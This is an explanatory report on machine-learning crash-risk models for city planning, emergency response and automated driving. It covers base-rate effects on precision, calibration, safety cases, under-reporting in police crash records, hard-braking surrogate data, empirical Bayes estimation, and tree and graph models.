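# Machine-learning prediction of traffic crashes for city planning, emergency response and automated driving: what safety assurance would require

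## What crash prediction is, and what it means to assure it

Crash prediction means estimating where and when road collisions will happen, using records of past crashes and data on roads, traffic, weather and driving. This is done with a crash-risk model, a statistical or learned model that produces an expected number of crashes, a probability of a crash, or a rank for a given place and period. The place is usually a road segment, which is a stretch of road or a junction that the model treats as one unit.

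Such an output can inform three different decisions. A highway agency choosing which junction to rebuild plans over years and needs to know which places will keep having crashes over that time. An ambulance service deciding where its crews should wait plans over hours. An automated vehicle's control system has seconds to brake, and for it the "place" is the patch of road in front of one car and the event is one particular collision.

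The time scale of a prediction largely determines how much harm a mistake does and whether anyone can correct it. If a city agency overlooks a dangerous junction, people may keep crashing there for years, but engineers also have those years to notice the problem. If an ambulance service acts on a wrong prediction, a crew still arrives, but later. If an automated vehicle fails to brake, nobody has time to intervene, and if it brakes hard for no reason, it may cause a crash.

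Road crashes killed 1.16 million people in 2025, according to the World Health Organization (WHO) (*Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed*, 2026). The death rate has fallen 21 percent since 2011, but the number of deaths has fallen only 9 percent, according to a notice from Global NCAP, a car-safety charity (*WHO reports road safety progress as global leaders adopt new Declaration*). In the United States, the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates that 36,640 people died in 2025, down from 39,254 in 2024 (*Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*, 2026). Its estimate for the first half of 2026 is 16,750 deaths (*Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*). Great Britain's final figure for 2025 is 1,538 deaths, according to Department for Transport statistics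 reported by TRL (2026), a transport research company, but the number of people killed or seriously injured rose 4 percent to 29,918.

Too few people die on any one street for a model to learn from those deaths. NHTSA estimates that 556 people died in traffic crashes in all of Wisconsin in 2025. Milwaukee County alone averaged 476 crashes of all severities per week between 2018 and 2020, according to *Forecasting the Emergence and Evolution of Crash Hotspots* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Most models therefore predict crashes rather than deaths, and a city that wants fewer deaths has to assess separately how severe those crashes are likely to be.

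### From black spots to neural networks

The field began with agencies counting the crashes at each place, ranking the places, and sending engineers to the worst of them, the "black spots". Mukhopadhyay, Pettet and colleagues (2020), in *A Review of Incident Prediction, Resource Allocation, and Dispatch Models*, call this crash frequency analysis, and note that the hotspot maps still in wide use rest on the same idea. The method is quick and anyone can check it, but it is loose because there is no standard definition of a black spot, according to *Black spot management and safety analysis road networks*, a review of national practice.

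A deeper problem with counting crashes is that the counts depend partly on luck. If 1,000 equally dangerous junctions average two crashes a year each, and the crashes are independent, chance alone will give about 17 of them six or more in any one year. An agency that rebuilds those 17 will see their crashes fall by about two thirds the next year, but it would have seen the same fall if it had done nothing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it makes every programme that picks its sites by their worst year look more effective than it is.

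Regression models partly solved this problem by estimating a junction's danger from features it shares with other junctions, such as its traffic and layout. The early models used ordinary linear regression, which suits crash counts badly because a count is a whole number and cannot fall below zero. Poisson regression, a method for counts of rare events, largely replaced it, but real crash counts usually vary more than a Poisson model allows, as Mukhopadhyay, Pettet and colleagues recount.

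Road engineers call the regression a safety performance function. It estimates how many crashes to expect on a type of road from its traffic and features. The American *Highway Safety Manual* supplies these functions for standard types of road, and *Statistical and Machine Learning Analysis of Traffic Accidents on US 158* (2025) describes the manual as a watershed in standardising prediction. An agency can combine the function's estimate with the site's own crash record, so that one unlucky year does not determine the result. This is the empirical Bayes method, which Elvik (2007), in *State-of-the-art approaches to road accident black spot management*, judged the best approach then available for identifying hazardous locations.

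Machine learning came into use for crash prediction as datasets grew. Mukhopadhyay (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence for Emergency Response*, reports extensive use of neural networks and of ensembles, which combine the outputs of many simpler models, to forecast crashes. Public agencies have adopted machine learning more unevenly. In interviews from the winter of 2022–23, published in the National Academies' *Implementing and Leveraging Machine Learning at State Departments of Transportation* (2024), Missouri's transportation department described a system that identifies high-risk locations in real time, while Nebraska's had tried machine learning on an inventory of guardrails and crosswalks. Predicting risk lets road authorities act before crashes happen. *When is a location a "black spot"?*, from the Dutch road-safety institute SWOV, notes that the Netherlands has fewer and fewer black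 spots left, and Dutch road authorities increasingly rank locations by risk indicators instead.

The system that Zhu and colleagues published in July 2026 is fairly representative of the field today. It divides each of six Wisconsin counties into a grid of 2,500 cells and uses four weeks of crash history to predict the injuries in each cell for the following week. The researchers tested it on 31 weeks of data held out of training. Averaged over the six counties, 71 percent of the hotspots it forecast lay within two kilometres of a real one, and it found 31 percent of the real hotspots. For a simpler neural network trained on the same data, those figures were 79 percent and 20 percent. Which system is better depends on what the forecasts are for.

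### Two kinds of error in one example city

Suppose a hypothetical city divides its road network into 2,500 segments and its day into 24 hours, giving 60,000 segment-and-hour pairs a day. If crashes occur in 60 of those pairs, the base rate, meaning the share of all cases in which a crash occurs, is 0.1 percent. These numbers are realistic. Milwaukee County's 476 crashes a week come to 68 a day, and its grid also has 2,500 cells, so an hourly forecast there would have a base rate of about 0.11 percent.

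Now give the city a model that catches 90 percent of the crashes and correctly clears 90 percent of the quiet cases. That sounds like a good model. One day's results look like this:

| | Crash | No crash | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 54 | 5,994 | 6,048 |
| No flag | 6 | 53,946 | 53,952 |
| Total | 60 | 59,940 | 60,000 |

The six crashes without a flag are false negatives, or misses. The 5,994 flags with no crash are false positives, or false alarms. Recall is the share of real crashes that the model flagged, here 54 of 60, or 90 percent. Precision is the share of the model's flags that were right, here 54 of 6,048, or about 0.9 percent.

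That last figure reflects how rare crashes are, not a fault in the model. Quiet cases outnumber crashes by 999 to one, so a 10 percent error rate on quiet cases produces about 100 false alarms for every crash. Any forecast of rare events has this problem, and the only ways around it are to make far fewer mistakes on quiet cases or to predict something less rare.

Accuracy, the share of all cases that a model classifies correctly, hides the problem. The model in the table is 90 percent accurate, but a program that always outputs "no crash" is 99.9 percent accurate without ever finding a crash. Mukhopadhyay makes a related point about tools that detect crashes from drivers' reports, whose users may care more about false alerts and the balance of precision and recall than about accuracy.

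The 6,048 flagged pairs are still almost nine times as likely to have a crash as the average pair, and about 80 times as likely as an unflagged one. Whether that is useful depends on what acting on a flag requires. The flags come to 252 an hour, and no ambulance service can keep a crew at 252 places. It might be practical to show a message on a roadside sign at all of them, asking drivers to slow down, but this would stop working if drivers learned to ignore it.

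The city can cut the number of flags by raising the threshold, the predicted risk above which someone acts. Suppose a higher threshold leaves 330 flags a day, 30 of them right. Precision rises to 9 percent, and the flags, at about 14 an hour, are few enough for a real fleet to handle. But recall drops to 50 percent, so the model misses 30 crashes a day instead of six. With a given model, fewer false alarms generally mean more misses. Zhu and colleagues describe the balance between precision and recall in their own system as an explicit choice for whoever deploys it.

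Their precision is 71 percent, while the example city's is below one percent, largely because they set an easier target. The base rate depends on the unit of prediction as well as the place. If Milwaukee's 476 weekly crashes were spread over 2,500 cells, as many as 19 percent of the cells could see a crash in a given week, but only about 0.1 percent in a given hour. The two-kilometre allowance also raises their precision. *Beta Distribution Learning for Reliable Roadway Crash Risk Assessment* (2025) reports the same 0.1 percent crash rate, but for a 25-square-metre piece of American road over a year. Precision figures from two studies are hardly comparable unless the studies use the same unit of prediction.

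### When the probability itself matters

Recall and precision depend only on which cases fall above the threshold. Many decisions also need an accurate probability, because someone has to weigh the risk against the drawbacks of acting. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 2 percent of the cases given a 2 percent probability end in a crash. If the example city's model gives 2 percent to 1,000 pairs, about 20 of them should have crashes. If only five do, the model overstates the risk fourfold, and a city that spends in proportion to the stated risk will spend four times as much on those pairs as the actual risk warrants.

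Calibration is separate from the ability to tell dangerous places from safe ones. Multiplying every probability by four would make a calibrated model overstate the risk, but it wouldn't change the ranking of road segments, so an agency with money for ten junctions would pick the same ten. A model that gives every pair in the city the same 0.1 percent is perfectly calibrated on average but useless for choosing among them.

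Errors of this sort are common, and Zhu and colleagues had to correct one. Their raw forecasts ran too high, so they multiplied each county's forecasts by a single factor between 0.4 and 0.6. That correction calls for caution. They chose the factors using 15 weeks that, by the study's calendar, ran from about February to May 2020, when the pandemic was reducing traffic, so some of the apparent excess may have been due to the lockdown. They also chose the factors to minimise forecast error rather than to make the expected and actual totals agree. Part of that error measure was average absolute error, which favours low forecasts when most cells are empty. The correction also caused the model to miss weaker hotspots in the sparsest counties, because it pushed them below the cut-off.

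### Safety assurance and the safety case

Suppose a model has good recall, tolerable precision and honest probabilities. Is it safe to use? Answering that is the business of safety assurance, the work of producing justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The usual product is a safety case: a structured argument, with evidence behind it, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. (The stages of building one come later, with the evidence that each use requires.)

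"Acceptably" in that definition means that some risk will remain, so somebody must say how much is tolerable and to whom. The "stated use" matters because evidence for one use may not support another. A model that ranks junctions well over five years may be very poor at identifying the most dangerous hours of a single day. The "stated conditions" matter because performance can vary from place to place. The Wisconsin system found 50 percent of the real hotspots in Dane County, a busy urban area, but averaged 31 percent over all six counties. A safety case based on Dane's figure would not cover the rural north of the state.

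The definition also covers a whole system, of which the model is only one part. Recall and precision measure a model's output on a dataset, but whether anyone is hurt depends on what people and machines then do. A model may correctly flag a district for the evening, but the dispatcher may send a crew there from a suburb, leaving the suburb without cover when a crash happens in it. An agency may rank the right junction first but build the wrong remedy. A vehicle may correctly predict a collision, but half a second too late for its brakes to prevent it. Testing the model alone would not have revealed any of these failures.

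A good arrangement can also reduce the harm from a model's mistakes. WHO describes the "safe system" approach, to which UN member states committed in July 2026, as accepting that people will always make mistakes on the road and designing roads, vehicles and speed limits to keep the impact survivable. Where a city has already lowered speeds at a junction, a miss by the crash-risk model is less likely to lead to a death.

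Nebraska's crosswalk inventory is a modest example of the same thing. A neural network searched images from a survey van for painted crossings. The state had no official plan for evaluating the network's accuracy, but consultants checked every crosswalk point by hand against aerial photographs, and the product was a list of 1,303 crossings on a map. According to the National Academies, the department had deliberately started with low-risk projects. If the same network had controlled a car's brakes at those crossings, no consultant could have checked its output before the car acted on it.

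## What the models learn from: crash records and substitute signals

The table for the example city assumed that the city knew about all 60 of its crashes. Real cities mostly know about the crashes that police recorded, and crash-risk models learn from those records. If a crash is not recorded, the model is trained as if it had not happened.

### From the street to the dataset

In Great Britain, police record most crashes at the scene, according to the Department for Transport's *Reported road casualty statistics*, a guide to data quality updated in May 2025. About a third of the records, mostly of less serious crashes, come from people who report at a police station afterwards, and some forces now take reports online. The officer fills in the STATS19 form, which has fields for the date, time, weather and road, a grid reference for the location, and details of each vehicle and each injured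 person. Police forces, local highway authorities and the department then check the records for problems such as duplicates and grid references outside the right local authority. If nobody can resolve an inconsistency in a minor field, the department typically sets the value to "unknown".

Many crashes are missing from STATS19. It covers only crashes on the public highway in which someone was hurt, so it leaves out crashes in car parks and on private drives, and all crashes that damaged only vehicles. According to the department, drivers who exchange details have no legal duty to report a crash, even if someone was injured. Some drivers who do have a duty ignore it, perhaps because they have been drinking. The police also fail to record some crashes reported to them, and what they record depends partly on where they patrol.

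Officers also have to judge at the roadside how badly someone is hurt, and the department says they tend to underestimate it. In some forces, the officer now picks the injury from a list and software works out the severity. Forces that switch to this method typically record more injuries as serious. A model trained on data from before and after the switch could wrongly attribute that increase to more dangerous roads. *GDPR-anonymous population overlap estimation* (Bowman, Flannagan and colleagues, 2024) points out that the categories Michigan's police use, such as "suspected minor" and "suspected serious", may not match a doctor's view. Ambulance records could correct these categories, but the state does not link those records to the police reports.

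Other crashes are recorded, but at the wrong place or time. Chung and Chang (2015), in *How accurate is accident data in road safety research?*, compared Korean police records of taxis hitting pedestrians with data from recorders in the taxis. On average, the police location was 84 metres off and the police time was 29 minutes off. The location errors had a standard deviation of 158 metres, so most were probably below the average and a few were very large. In a dense city centre, 84 metres can be the distance to the next junction. The time errors would be worse for an hourly forecast like the example city's. If crashes happen evenly through the hour, errors averaging 29 minutes put nearly half of them in the wrong hour.

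Analysts then have to attach each grid reference to a road segment, which can lose or move more crashes. *Measurement Error Models for Spatial Network Lattice Data* (2022) studied crashes in Leeds from 2011 to 2019, using a map that covered only some of the city's streets. The researchers dropped every crash more than 10 metres from a mapped street, assuming it had happened on an unmapped one, and moved the rest to the nearest point on the map. This rule is reasonable when grid references are accurate to about 10 metres. With errors as large as the Korean ones, it would discard many crashes and assign others to the wrong street.

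### Whose injuries go missing

British police hear about almost every road death but far fewer injuries, and the share they hear about depends on who was hurt. Researchers usually measure this by comparing police records with hospital records. *Vehicle-related injuries in and around a medium sized Swedish City* compared the two for 2013. The hospital treated 767 people for injuries from vehicle crashes in public traffic areas, and the police had recorded 232 of them, or 30 percent. The police had recorded 61 percent of the injured car occupants and 59 percent of the pedestrians hit by a vehicle, though the hospital treated only 32 such pedestrians. They had recorded only 8 percent of the injured cyclists, who therefore made up 55 percent of the injured but only 14 percent of the police record.

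Comparisons elsewhere also find large gaps. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of American police reports, summarises older work from New Zealand, Scotland and Hong Kong. Among poorer countries, *Mortality and Morbidity of Urban Road Traffic Crashes in Africa* covers Bamako in Mali, and *Differences in police, ambulance, and emergency department reporting of traffic injuries* covers a highway in Pakistan.

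| Place | People compared | Share in police records | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | Vehicle occupants in hospital | Under two thirds | *Counting the Uncounted* |
| Scotland | Road casualties admitted to hospital | 55% | *Counting the Uncounted* |
| Hong Kong | Casualties needing hospital care | 57.5–59.9% | *Counting the Uncounted* |
| Hong Kong | Children and cyclists among them | About a third | *Counting the Uncounted* |
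| Bamako | All casualties (estimated) | 17% | *Mortality and Morbidity of Urban Road Traffic Crashes in Africa* |
| Karachi–Hala road | All injured (estimated) | 10% | *Differences in police, ambulance, and emergency department reporting of traffic injuries* |

On the Pakistani road, police recorded only one death in five, so even deaths are not a safe count everywhere.

The Bamako figure comes from a method called capture-recapture, which estimates how many people are on neither of two lists. Health facilities listed 3,587 casualties and the police listed 1,432, with 603 people on both lists. So the police list contained about 17 percent of the health facilities' patients. If it also contained 17 percent of the other casualties, the total was about 8,500. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a person more likely to be on the other. Severe crashes probably bring both police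 and ambulances, in which case the true total is higher.

In the United States, about 60 percent of damage-only crashes and 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to police, according to *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)*, a report for NHTSA by Blincoe, Miller and colleagues (2023). *Method for recovering data on unreported low-severity crashes* (Morando, 2025) estimates that about 77 percent of damage-only rear-end crashes, a common type, go unreported. Morando assumed that the number of crashes falls exponentially as severity rises and that more severe crashes are more likely to be reported, then fitted both curves to the recorded crashes to estimate how many were missing. The estimate depends on the assumed curves because nobody observed the missing crashes.

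Missing records of minor crashes matter even if the aim is to prevent deaths, because most models learn from crashes of every severity, and a gap in the minor ones affects where a model predicts the serious ones. Blincoe and colleagues say that unreported injury crashes tend to involve only minor or moderate injuries, but the missing 45 percent in Scotland were people admitted to hospital.

Gaps in crash records do more harm when they are uneven, because they can then change which streets appear most dangerous. If police everywhere recorded 60 percent of crashes, every street's count would shrink in proportion and the ranking would stay the same. But suppose 20 cyclists a year are hurt at one junction and five car occupants at another. At the Swedish reporting rates, police would record one or two people at the first junction and three at the second, so an agency relying on police counts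 would rebuild the second one first.

Gaps in police records can also change over time. In 2020, pandemic lockdowns cut car traffic in Britain, and cycle traffic rose 46 percent. Hospital admissions of cyclists in England rose 17 percent, but police figures for seriously injured cyclists in Great Britain rose only 2 percent, according to the Department for Transport's *Other sources of information on road casualties* (2021). For pedestrians and motorcyclists, the two sources agreed to within a percentage point. The department concluded that police data capture the overall trend well, which seems fair, but a city using them to plan cycle lanes would have missed most of the increase in cyclist injuries.

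In some cities, it isn't clear which crash record to use. *Trends in collisions and traffic mortality rates in Mexico City* compared six data sources and found that their counts of collisions in 2022 ranged from 7,596 to 87,362. Between 2015 and 2022, collisions fell 38 percent in one source and 3 percent in another.

### Why testing does not reveal the gap

Researchers usually test a crash-risk model on later records from the same police force that supplied its training data, so a crash that nobody recorded can't count as a miss. Suppose the example city has 100 crashes a day, of which police record 60, and many of the other 40 involve cyclists on side streets where the model predicts little risk. If the model flags 54 of the recorded crashes and 12 of the unrecorded ones, its measured recall is 90 percent, but its true recall is 66 percent. The test also counts the 12 correct flags for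 unrecorded crashes as false alarms.

More test data from the same police would make the figure more precise without correcting it. To find the missing crashes, the city needs a source that doesn't depend on the police, such as hospital or ambulance records. Even a modest sample from one would show roughly how many crashes are missing and who was involved in them.

### Turning police narratives into data

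Even when police record a crash, the form may omit why it happened. The officer's written account often has more detail. It may mention that a driver fell asleep or was on the phone when the corresponding box is blank or the form has no such box. The form can also list a factor that wasn't present. *Estimating Uncoded Crash Factors with Tabular Foundation and System One Models* (2026) cites a review in which the narrative described speeding in only about half of the crashes that police had designated as speeding-related.

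Texas has about 5 million usable crash narratives from 2017 to 2025, too many to read by hand. In *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, Rafe and Das (2026) tested whether a model could read them instead. They used Jev, which the company TypeSafe released in September 2026. Jev takes a document and a list of questions with fixed answers, and returns a probability for each answer without writing any text. Rafe and Das ran a short list of 10 questions on 499,500 narratives and a full list of 27 on 195,857, of which 150,000 were a random sample. The full list cost about 15 cents per thousand narratives, so running it on the whole collection would cost about $774.

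To check the answers, three people with graduate training in transport safety labelled 400 of the narratives, producing 2,416 usable judgments. They had to label what the narrative stated, even if they thought something else had happened. Against their labels, Jev's precision was 90 percent and its recall was 91 percent.

Jev's probabilities were less good. Calibration error, the average gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency, was 0.0231, or 2.3 percentage points. That is large relative to how rare the factors were. On average they were present 2.7 percent of the time, while Jev's average probability was 4.8 percent, an overstatement of about 80 percent. Part of the problem is that Jev gives probabilities in steps of 1 percent and never returned zero, so its lowest probability was 1 percent. Only about 0.1 percent of narratives mention a pregnancy, so adding up Jev's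 probabilities would overstate the number of such narratives roughly tenfold.

Rafe and Das then used some of the human labels to correct the probabilities with a simple formula with two parameters. On narratives they had held back for testing, the calibration error fell to 0.0069. The labelling took each person about three and a half hours, a short time for a correction that could apply to a state's entire archive.

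The check would still have been needed with a more accurate model. The researchers gave the same narratives to two general-purpose language models. Claude Fable 5.1 matched the human labels more closely than Jev did but had a slightly larger calibration error, 0.0282. GPT-5.6 Sol had by far the smallest calibration error, 0.0027, but missed more of the factors in the narratives.

With the corrected probabilities, the narratives add an estimated 10,747 injury and fatal crashes a year to the 28,057 that the coded boxes attribute to nine factors. A crash with two factors counts twice. The phone-use count changes most, from 732 crashes a year to about 2,066. That increase is believable because the human readers confirmed 90 percent of the phone-use flags that appeared only in the narratives. They confirmed 15 percent of such flags for unbelted occupants and 29 percent for wrong-way driving. Those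 two factors supply about a fifth of the 10,747, so the total is less reliable than the phone figure.

A city would use this method mainly to choose remedies. If phones matter almost three times as much as the official record suggests, enforcement might do more than a new junction layout. The method cannot help with under-reporting, because a crash that police never recorded has no narrative.

### Near misses and other surrogate measures

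Because crashes are rare and under-reported, researchers have long looked for more frequent events to count instead, such as hard braking or near misses. These events are called surrogate measures. In the 1980s the US Federal Highway Administration published guidelines for observers who stood at junctions and counted conflicts between road users. Cameras and sensors now do much of this counting.

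Time to collision is how long two road users have before they hit each other if neither changes speed or direction. A car 20 metres behind a slower one and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds. Post-encroachment time is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. If a pedestrian steps clear of a car's path and the car passes through that spot one second later, the post-encroachment time is one second. Time to collision is a projection, so it can be short even when a driver is braking in good time. Post-encroachment time describes what happened, but it only applies when paths cross.

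A surrogate is useful only if it reflects real crash risk. Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026), in *From Lagging to Leading*, cite two conditions for this from earlier research on near-crashes. The surrogate event should have a similar cause to the crash, and its frequency should be strongly linked to crash frequency, so that places with many surrogate events also have many crashes.

Researchers can test the second condition with statistics. Testing the first requires knowing how crashes happen, and a surrogate can easily meet it for some crashes but not others. Hard braking shares a cause with many rear-end crashes, where traffic stops suddenly and one driver reacts too late. But a driver who falls asleep and leaves the road may never brake. A city that ranked its roads by hard braking alone would tend to overlook the roads where drivers fall asleep.

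### Google's study of hard braking

Li and colleagues, who work at Google and several universities, tested whether crashes are more frequent on road segments where hard braking is more frequent. Their braking data came from Android Auto, which connects a phone to a car's display. Google's own summary, *Hard-braking events as indicators of road segment crash risk* (Arora and Li, 2026), defines hard braking as slowing by more than 3 metres per second every second. The researchers divided the number of hard-braking events on each segment by the distance that participating cars had driven there, then compared this rate with ten years of police-reported crashes on about 100,000 segments in California and 65,000 in Virginia.

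Braking data is attractive because it is so plentiful. In the study, 18 times as many road segments had hard-braking events as had reported crashes. On a local road that might go years without a crash, an agency would have usable braking data within weeks.

The researchers tested the link with negative binomial regression, a method for counts that vary more than a Poisson model allows. They adjusted for traffic, segment length, road type, number of lanes, ramps and bends. In both states, segments with more hard braking had more crashes, and the result was statistically significant. But the coefficient, which measures how steeply crashes rise with braking, was 0.23 in Virginia and only 0.02 in California.

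The regression uses the logarithm of the braking rate. If this is the natural logarithm, as is usual, doubling the hard-braking rate is associated with about 17 percent more crashes in Virginia and 1.4 percent more in California. The California effect is distinguishable from zero mainly because the sample is large. The researchers suggest that traffic, road design and driving habits might explain the difference between the states but did not test this. Until someone does, an agency in a third state can't know which figure is closer to its own.

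Google's showcase example is a stretch of California freeway where Highways 101 and 880 meet. Its hard-braking rate was about 70 times the state's freeway average, and it had a crash about every six weeks for a decade. Arora and Li present this as a success for the braking data, but by the study's California coefficient, 70 times as much braking goes with only about 9 percent more crashes, other things being equal. The ramps may explain more, since California segments with a ramp had about three and a half times the crash rate of similar segments without one. Arora and Li also describe the site as the California freeway with the highest crash rate, so its crash record would look bad whatever its braking rate. A better test would take the segments with the most hard braking and count how many had unusually many crashes.

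Another weakness is that the braking data come from September 2025 and the crashes from the preceding ten years. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the findings to things that change slowly, such as road layout. Because the crashes came first, the study also did not test prediction. Arora and Li call hard braking a "leading" indicator, one that gives warning before crashes accumulate, but showing this would require braking data from one year and crashes from the next.

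*Evaluating Harsh Braking Events as a Surrogate Measure of Crash Risk*, published in March 2026, avoids the mismatch between periods by comparing braking and about 45,000 crashes on New Jersey's interstates over the same six months of 2024. It found about 1 percent more crashes for each extra braking event on a one-mile segment. This supports the link but doesn't show that the braking came first. The result can't be combined directly with Google's, because the New Jersey study counted any deceleration above about 1.8 m/s², and many of those events would have been too gentle for Google to include.

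### When no data looks like no danger

In Google's study, road segments with no recorded hard braking had slightly higher crash rates than segments with a little, though much lower rates than segments with a lot. Li and colleagues explain that the segments with none were not the safest because too few participating cars had driven on them for any hard braking to be recorded.

A typical road segment can easily record no hard-braking events in a month. Virginia's local roads averaged about 0.02 events per vehicle mile. At that rate, if participating cars make 50 trips in a month along a 0.3-mile segment, they should produce 0.3 events on average, and the chance of recording none is roughly 74 percent.

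A braking rate of zero from 50 trips is therefore very weak evidence of safety, while a zero from 50,000 trips would be strong evidence. A model that receives only the braking rate gets the same input in both cases. It also needs the number of trips, so that it can rely more on the average for similar roads where there are few trips, as the empirical Bayes method does with crash counts.

The data is probably sparser in some parts of a city than in others. Google's data comes only from trips with navigation running, in cars that work with Android Auto. This leaves out people with iPhones, many older cars, and drivers who know the way and don't use navigation. Poorer neighbourhoods probably have more of the older cars, so their streets may have less data and more misleading zeros. The New Jersey study's fleet data came from Drivewyze, a service for truck drivers, who may brake differently from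 commuters.

Cyclists and pedestrians produce no braking data of their own. A connected car may record a near miss if its driver brakes hard for a child on a crossing, but it records nothing when a cyclist skids on a wet tram track. In Britain's National Travel Survey, just over a third of the injuries that cyclists, motorcyclists and pedestrians reported involved a fall or a single bike, according to the UK Data Service, a research-data archive. The survey also found almost seven times as many cycling injuries as the police recorded, though many were only cuts and bruises. Adding connected-car data to police data therefore does little to fill the gaps for the road users that police data covers worst.

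Hospitals treat many of these people but often don't know where the injury happened. *A Transport Policy Whose Injury Impacts May Go Unnoticed* notes that Norwegian health records contain no location, so highway agencies can't use them to find the worst places. It proposes that staff ask patients to point to the spot on a digital map, since most have only slight injuries.

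## How a model turns data into a risk estimate

Highway agencies have long estimated crash risk with a safety performance function, an equation that fits on one line. An agency should pay for a newer model only if it outperforms this function.

### The safety performance function

The function multiplies exposure, meaning how much driving takes place on a road segment, by the effects of the segment's features:

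μ = length × traffic × exp(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Here, μ (mu) is the expected number of crashes in a period. Each x is a feature, such as lane width or the number of driveways, and each b is a coefficient that the regression estimates from past crashes. The exponential, exp, turns each feature's effect into a multiplier and keeps the expected count above zero. Many versions also raise traffic volume to a power, because doubling the traffic on a road does not always double its crashes.

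Suppose a half-mile segment carries 11,000 vehicles a day, or about 2 million vehicle-miles a year. If plain roads of its type have 1.6 crashes per million vehicle-miles, the estimate is 3.2 crashes a year. If the segment also has many driveways, and the coefficient for them is 0.22, the estimate rises by a factor of exp(0.22), or about 1.25, to 4 crashes a year.

Actual counts vary around that figure. In a Poisson model, the variance of the counts (their average squared distance from the mean) equals μ, so segments like this one would have a variance of 4. Real counts usually vary more, which is called overdispersion, because segments with the same recorded features still differ in other ways, such as a badly timed signal or a hedge that hides oncoming cars. Negative binomial regression allows for this by setting the variance to μ + kμ², where k is an overdispersion parameter estimated from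 the data. With k = 0.5, the variance for this segment is 4 + 0.5 × 16 = 12, three times the Poisson figure.

### Separating danger from luck

Suppose the segment had 10 crashes last year instead of the expected 4. It may be unusually dangerous, it may have had bad luck, or both. Because of regression to the mean, its count will probably fall next year even if nobody changes the road, but probably not all the way to 4.

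The empirical Bayes method estimates how far the count will fall. It takes a weighted average of the expected count and the observed one:

w = 1 / (1 + kμ)

estimate = w × μ + (1 − w) × observed count

Here kμ is 2, so w is 1/3, and the estimate is 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 10 = 8 crashes a year. An agency would overstate the risk by a quarter if it used only last year's count of 10, and understate it by half if it used only the safety performance function's prediction of 4.

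The weight w is the share of the variance in crash counts that comes from chance in a single year. In the negative binomial model, each segment has its own long-run crash rate, and these rates vary around μ with a variance of kμ². Chance adds a further variance of μ, so w is μ / (μ + kμ²), which simplifies to 1 / (1 + kμ). In the example, chance accounts for 4 of a total variance of 12, so the method moves the observed count a third of the way towards μ, which is also 4.

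If k were zero, as with the 1,000 equally dangerous junctions described earlier, all the variation would be due to chance and the observed count would not affect the estimate. A longer record gets more weight. Over three years, μ for this segment would be 12 and w would fall to 1/7.

Empirical Bayes corrects for luck but not for under-reporting, because the observed count and the expected count both come from the same police records.

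### Tree ensembles

A regression has a fixed form that an analyst has to choose. If narrow lanes are dangerous only on fast roads, the analyst has to think of that and add a term for it. A decision tree can find such combinations in the data. A program searches a table of junctions and their features for the yes-or-no question, such as "Does the junction have traffic lights?", that best separates junctions with many crashes from junctions with few. It then repeats the search within each group. The tree's prediction for a new junction is the average crash count of the training junctions with the same answers.

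Small changes in the data can produce a very different tree, so analysts combine many trees. A random forest trains each tree on a different random sample of the data and averages their predictions. Boosting, of which XGBoost is a popular version, builds small trees in sequence, fitting each one to the errors of the earlier trees.

*Predicting Crash Occurrence at Intersections in Texas* (Charm, Wang and colleagues) compared these methods with a negative binomial regression that allowed for extra zeros. Of the 707,161 junctions studied, 74 percent had no recorded crash between 2010 and 2019, and one had 996. The 42 features included traffic, lanes, signals, rainfall and the distance to the nearest hospital. The researchers trained the models on 70 percent of the junctions and tested them on the rest. The training and test data covered the same ten years, so the test showed how well the models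 estimated crashes at junctions outside the training set, but not how well they predicted future crashes.

The researchers scored the models by R², the share of the variation in crash counts that the predictions account for. A perfect model scores 1, and one that predicts the average count for every junction scores 0. The random forest scored 0.53, and two boosting methods scored almost the same. The regression scored −1.44.

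Something is wrong with a regression that predicts so much worse than the plain average. One likely cause is its treatment of traffic, which Charm and colleagues describe as an ordinary standardised feature. The regression takes the exponential of a weighted sum of its features, so expected crashes grow exponentially with traffic and the busiest junctions can get absurdly high predictions. A safety performance function avoids this by treating traffic as exposure. The comparison therefore shows that tree ensembles beat a badly specified regression, but it is little evidence of how they would do against a good one.

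The forest's R² of 0.53 also overstates its accuracy, because much of the score comes from distinguishing busy junctions with traffic lights from quiet ones without. When the researchers left out the quietest junctions and modelled the two kinds separately, R² fell to about 0.25 for junctions with lights and 0.29 for those without. It rose to 0.83 on artificially balanced data, but real junctions are not balanced. An agency deciding which junction to rebuild is mostly choosing among busy ones, so it should expect an R² closer to the lower figures.

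Tree ensembles usually predict extreme cases poorly. A forest averages past cases, so its estimates tend to be too low for the junctions with the most crashes, which an agency most wants to find. At Texas junctions with traffic lights, the forest's typical error was 63 crashes over the ten years, by a measure that gives large errors extra weight.

### Graph models of the road network

A tree ensemble normally treats each junction as a separate row in a table, but a junction's danger may also depend on its surroundings. For example, drivers leaving a motorway may reach the first junction too fast. A graph neural network can take these surroundings into account. Its input is a map with junctions as points and roads as the links between them, and a list of numbers describes each junction and road.

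The computation runs in rounds. In each round, a small neural network turns the numbers for each neighbouring junction, and for the road that leads to it, into a "message". The model adds up or averages the messages that arrive at a junction, and a second network combines the result with the junction's own numbers to produce new ones. With addition, one round is:

new xᵢ = φ(xᵢ, sum over neighbours j of ψ(xᵢ, xⱼ, vᵢⱼ))

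Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the numbers for two neighbouring junctions, vᵢⱼ describes the road between them, and ψ and φ are the two networks. After two rounds, the numbers for a junction depend on everything within two links of it. A final step converts them into a crash count or probability for a junction or a road. Training adjusts the networks until these outputs fit past crashes as closely as possible.

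Researchers usually evaluate these models by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen place with a crash a higher score than a randomly chosen place without one. Random guessing gives 50 percent and a perfect ranking gives 100 percent.

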